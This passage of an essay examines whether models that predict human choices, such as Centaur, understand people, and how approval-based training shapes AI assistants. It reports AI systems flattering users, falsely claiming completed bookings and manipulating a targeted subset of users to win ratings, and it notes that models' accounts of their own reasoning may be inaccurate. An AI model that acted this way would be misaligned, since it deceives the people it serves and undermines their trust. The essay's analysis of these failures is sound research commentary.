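The largest argument about whether predicting people amounts to understanding them concerns Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what each participant chose. They then used this text, which covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, to further train Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta.

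The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64 per cent to the choices these people made, compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These percentages are converted from the paper's measure of fit.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-way choice, or tested it on logic problems, which its training data did not include.

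Binz and colleagues called Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Several groups of critics replied that it had found a shortcut. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat themselves. Liu and Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) by deleting everything from the prompts except people's choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of four tasks. When they replaced the instructions with one that told it to always choose the letter J, Centaur kept predicting the choices people had actually made.

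Liu and Ding take the second result as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions, but I think it is weaker evidence than they suggest. The text showed a participant who had been told to choose J and kept choosing other letters, and anyone asked to predict that participant's next choice would stop expecting J too.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test on fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. They blanked out what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, but kept the layout of the text instead of deleting it. This destroyed 76 per cent of what the models had learned and left them doing worse than chance. The strong version of the shortcut charge is therefore wrong, at least for models of this type, because the record of past choices alone does not account for their predictions. But Oh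 and Gobet agree with the critics on the larger point, writing that these models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". The models are useful for estimating how predictable people are in a given experiment, which helps psychologists work out how much their own theories have left to explain.

A model's predictions can also look better than they are because the model sees each of a person's real choices before predicting the next. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one button pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, until the odds swap halfway through. People notice after a few losses and change buttons. Suppose someone changes only once in 100 turns. A rule that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on 98 of the 99 turns after the first, although it contains nothing about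 why the person changed. If the same rule plays the game itself, it never changes buttons, even after the odds swap.

Centaur did something similar. It predicted choices in this game well, but when it had to play a whole game based on its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had run tests of this kind and found humanlike results, including on a second game that Namazova and colleagues also tried. The two groups measured different aspects of play, so both may be right, but good average scores evidently don't guarantee that the system will respond to change as a person would. Recommenders are in the same position as the rule, because they see each new click before predicting the next one. They can therefore look accurate until a person's circumstances change, for example through the loss of a job.

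Orr, Cranford and colleagues object to Centaur on different grounds in *Not Even Wrong* (2025). A theory of memory rules out some behaviour, such as remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could probably learn to fit data showing such behaviour as easily as data from real people, so we learn little about how minds work from its success. They describe it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

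This argument matters more to psychologists than to someone deciding whether to rely on a recommender, who doesn't need a theory of memory. A more relevant limit is that the instructions in many of these experiments give people a goal, such as winning as many points as possible, so the motive is known from the start. Outside the laboratory, the motive is what we are trying to find out, and we could not tell from even a perfect score on all 160 experiments whether a model can identify it.

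### Training assistants on approval

Even if a language model could interpret motives well, its developer would still have to decide what it should do with them, and one common answer is to please the user. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give responses that people rate highly. But a thumbs-up is also behaviour, and someone may give one because the answer was correct, because it was kind or because it agreed with them. The log is the same in each case, so training on ratings runs into the inversion problem that the language model was supposed to solve.

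OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had started flattering users, endorsing their doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the standard evaluations looked good and a trial had correctly indicated that users liked it.

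In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, in scenarios such as therapy and travel booking. Some models learned to claim that a booking had gone through when it hadn't, because the user gave a rating before finding out. Others encouraged users' harmful habits. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward manipulation, the model learned to recognise those users and manipulate only them. Recognising them took a kind of skill at reading people, which the training led the model to use against them. Filtering bad examples out of the training data sometimes helped, but sometimes produced subtler forms of the same behaviour.

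Those experiments used simulated users, so they can't show how many real people would reward such treatment. Cheng and colleagues partly answered that question in 2025 in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again.

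Work from 2026 points to another, less obvious problem. Oh and Gobet cite new research by Binz and colleagues, which found that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes it match human behaviour less closely, across models of different makes and sizes. Ye and colleagues give a plausible reason. Raters reward answers that seem helpful, normal or socially desirable, and averaging over many raters favours the majority's view, so the process doesn't reward a model for representing an unusual person accurately. They also report that general-purpose models tend to overestimate socially desirable traits when judging people from their writing. An assistant trained this way may therefore tend to suggest flattering motives, such as telling the owner of the smart pantry that they keep buying Doritos because they are generous to guests.

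The film conversations support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues asked whether a proposed next step in the conversation would work, the models answered "yes" about 93 per cent of the time, including in nearly all the cases where the right answer was "no". Li and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to agree. Their test can't show that training on approval caused the tendency, but a recommender that predicts success for almost every suggestion is of little use as an adviser.

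### Recording values instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should not aim to match people's preferences, however well they infer them, because preferences leave out much of what people value. It proposes that a system should instead meet standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. We expect careers advisers, for example, to tell clients when they have almost no chance of getting a job they want, whatever their reasons for wanting it. A rule of that sort protects people even when the system doesn't know their motives.

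*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the motives but recording them better. A person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" to the recommender, "daily active users" to the company and "quarterly revenue" to investors, and more of the original wish is lost at each step. A list of preferences can't prevent this because it doesn't record reasons. If someone puts career before relationships, the list looks the same whether they do so out of ambition or under pressure from others.

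Edelman and colleagues also criticise the usual substitute, which is to write values down as ordinary text and trust a language model to interpret them. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing tastes, cravings and social pressure, and that record how one value supports another. Here is an invented example of how each approach might describe the man with the sore back.

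| Approach | What the system stores | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | He picks the cancer video over the stretches | It leaves out that he picked it from fear |
| Values as text | "My health is important to me" | It could justify showing either video |
| Thick model | He wants to be fit *so that* he can play with his children, and alarming videos don't help with that | Somebody has to decide what counts as a value |

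The third description is the most useful when the system encounters something new. Given a video about back surgery, the system could consider whether it would help him play with his children, which the first description gives it no basis for doing.

The weakness in the last row is serious, though. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists who "clean up" preferences by excluding choices made through addiction or poor information, because the economists must rely on their own view of what counts as addiction or enough information. Their own format has the same problem, since it accepts love and responsibility as values but rejects fads. They compare the format to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. But people disagree much more about values than about grammar, and what one person considers a passing fad can be another's vocation. The format's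 assumptions would at least be written down, so people could dispute them.

The approach is also still largely theoretical, with few working examples, according to Edelman and colleagues. They envisage, for example, an assistant that would check what a user means by "health" and learn that it is vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. Good doctors already ask this kind of question, and a language model could plausibly learn to ask it too.

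### Convincing explanations that are wrong

All of these proposals would have a system give a motive in words, which persuades people in a way that a score doesn't. If a court's system gives a defendant a 40 per cent risk of missing his hearing, a judge may wonder why. If it adds that he has been avoiding the court since his last conviction, the question seems settled, even though the system may have no more evidence than before. The system may also have learned from human writing the common belief that people miss court on purpose, which the trials of text reminders suggest is often mistaken.

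Users won't always notice when a model gets their motives wrong, because people readily accept plausible theories about their own behaviour, as the shoppers with the identical stockings did. A viewer who reads that he watches disaster videos "to stay informed" may well agree, and the system will then record his agreement as confirmation. Users also can't rely on the system's explanations of its own behaviour. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. A feed could therefore give fluent but false explanations of both the user's actions and its own.

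A case in the Centaur paper suggests a way to test and correct such explanations. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of how people chose between two products that four experts had rated. The explanation was that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This was plausible and fitted the choices better than the three explanations in the original study, but Centaur, which offers no explanations, still predicted the choices much better. The researchers looked at the cases where Centaur was right and the explanation was wrong, and found people siding with a reliable expert against the majority. They revised the explanation to say that people weigh both considerations at once, and it then predicted the choices as well as Centaur did.

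A black-box predictor can be used to test a persuasive explanation. A recommender could test suggested motives in a similar way, by working out what each one implies the person will do and seeing which forecast comes true. If a job-seeker ignores distant vacancies because she has no car, she should respond to one beside a railway station, but if the reason is that she cares for her mother, she probably won't. The system could also ask her, and treat her answer as further but not conclusive evidence.

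This works for people who make many small choices and lose little when they get one wrong. A court may have only one missed hearing to explain, and if it jails the defendant, it cannot find out whether a reminder would have brought him in. The court can at most show him the motive the system suggested and let him dispute it before anyone acts on it.
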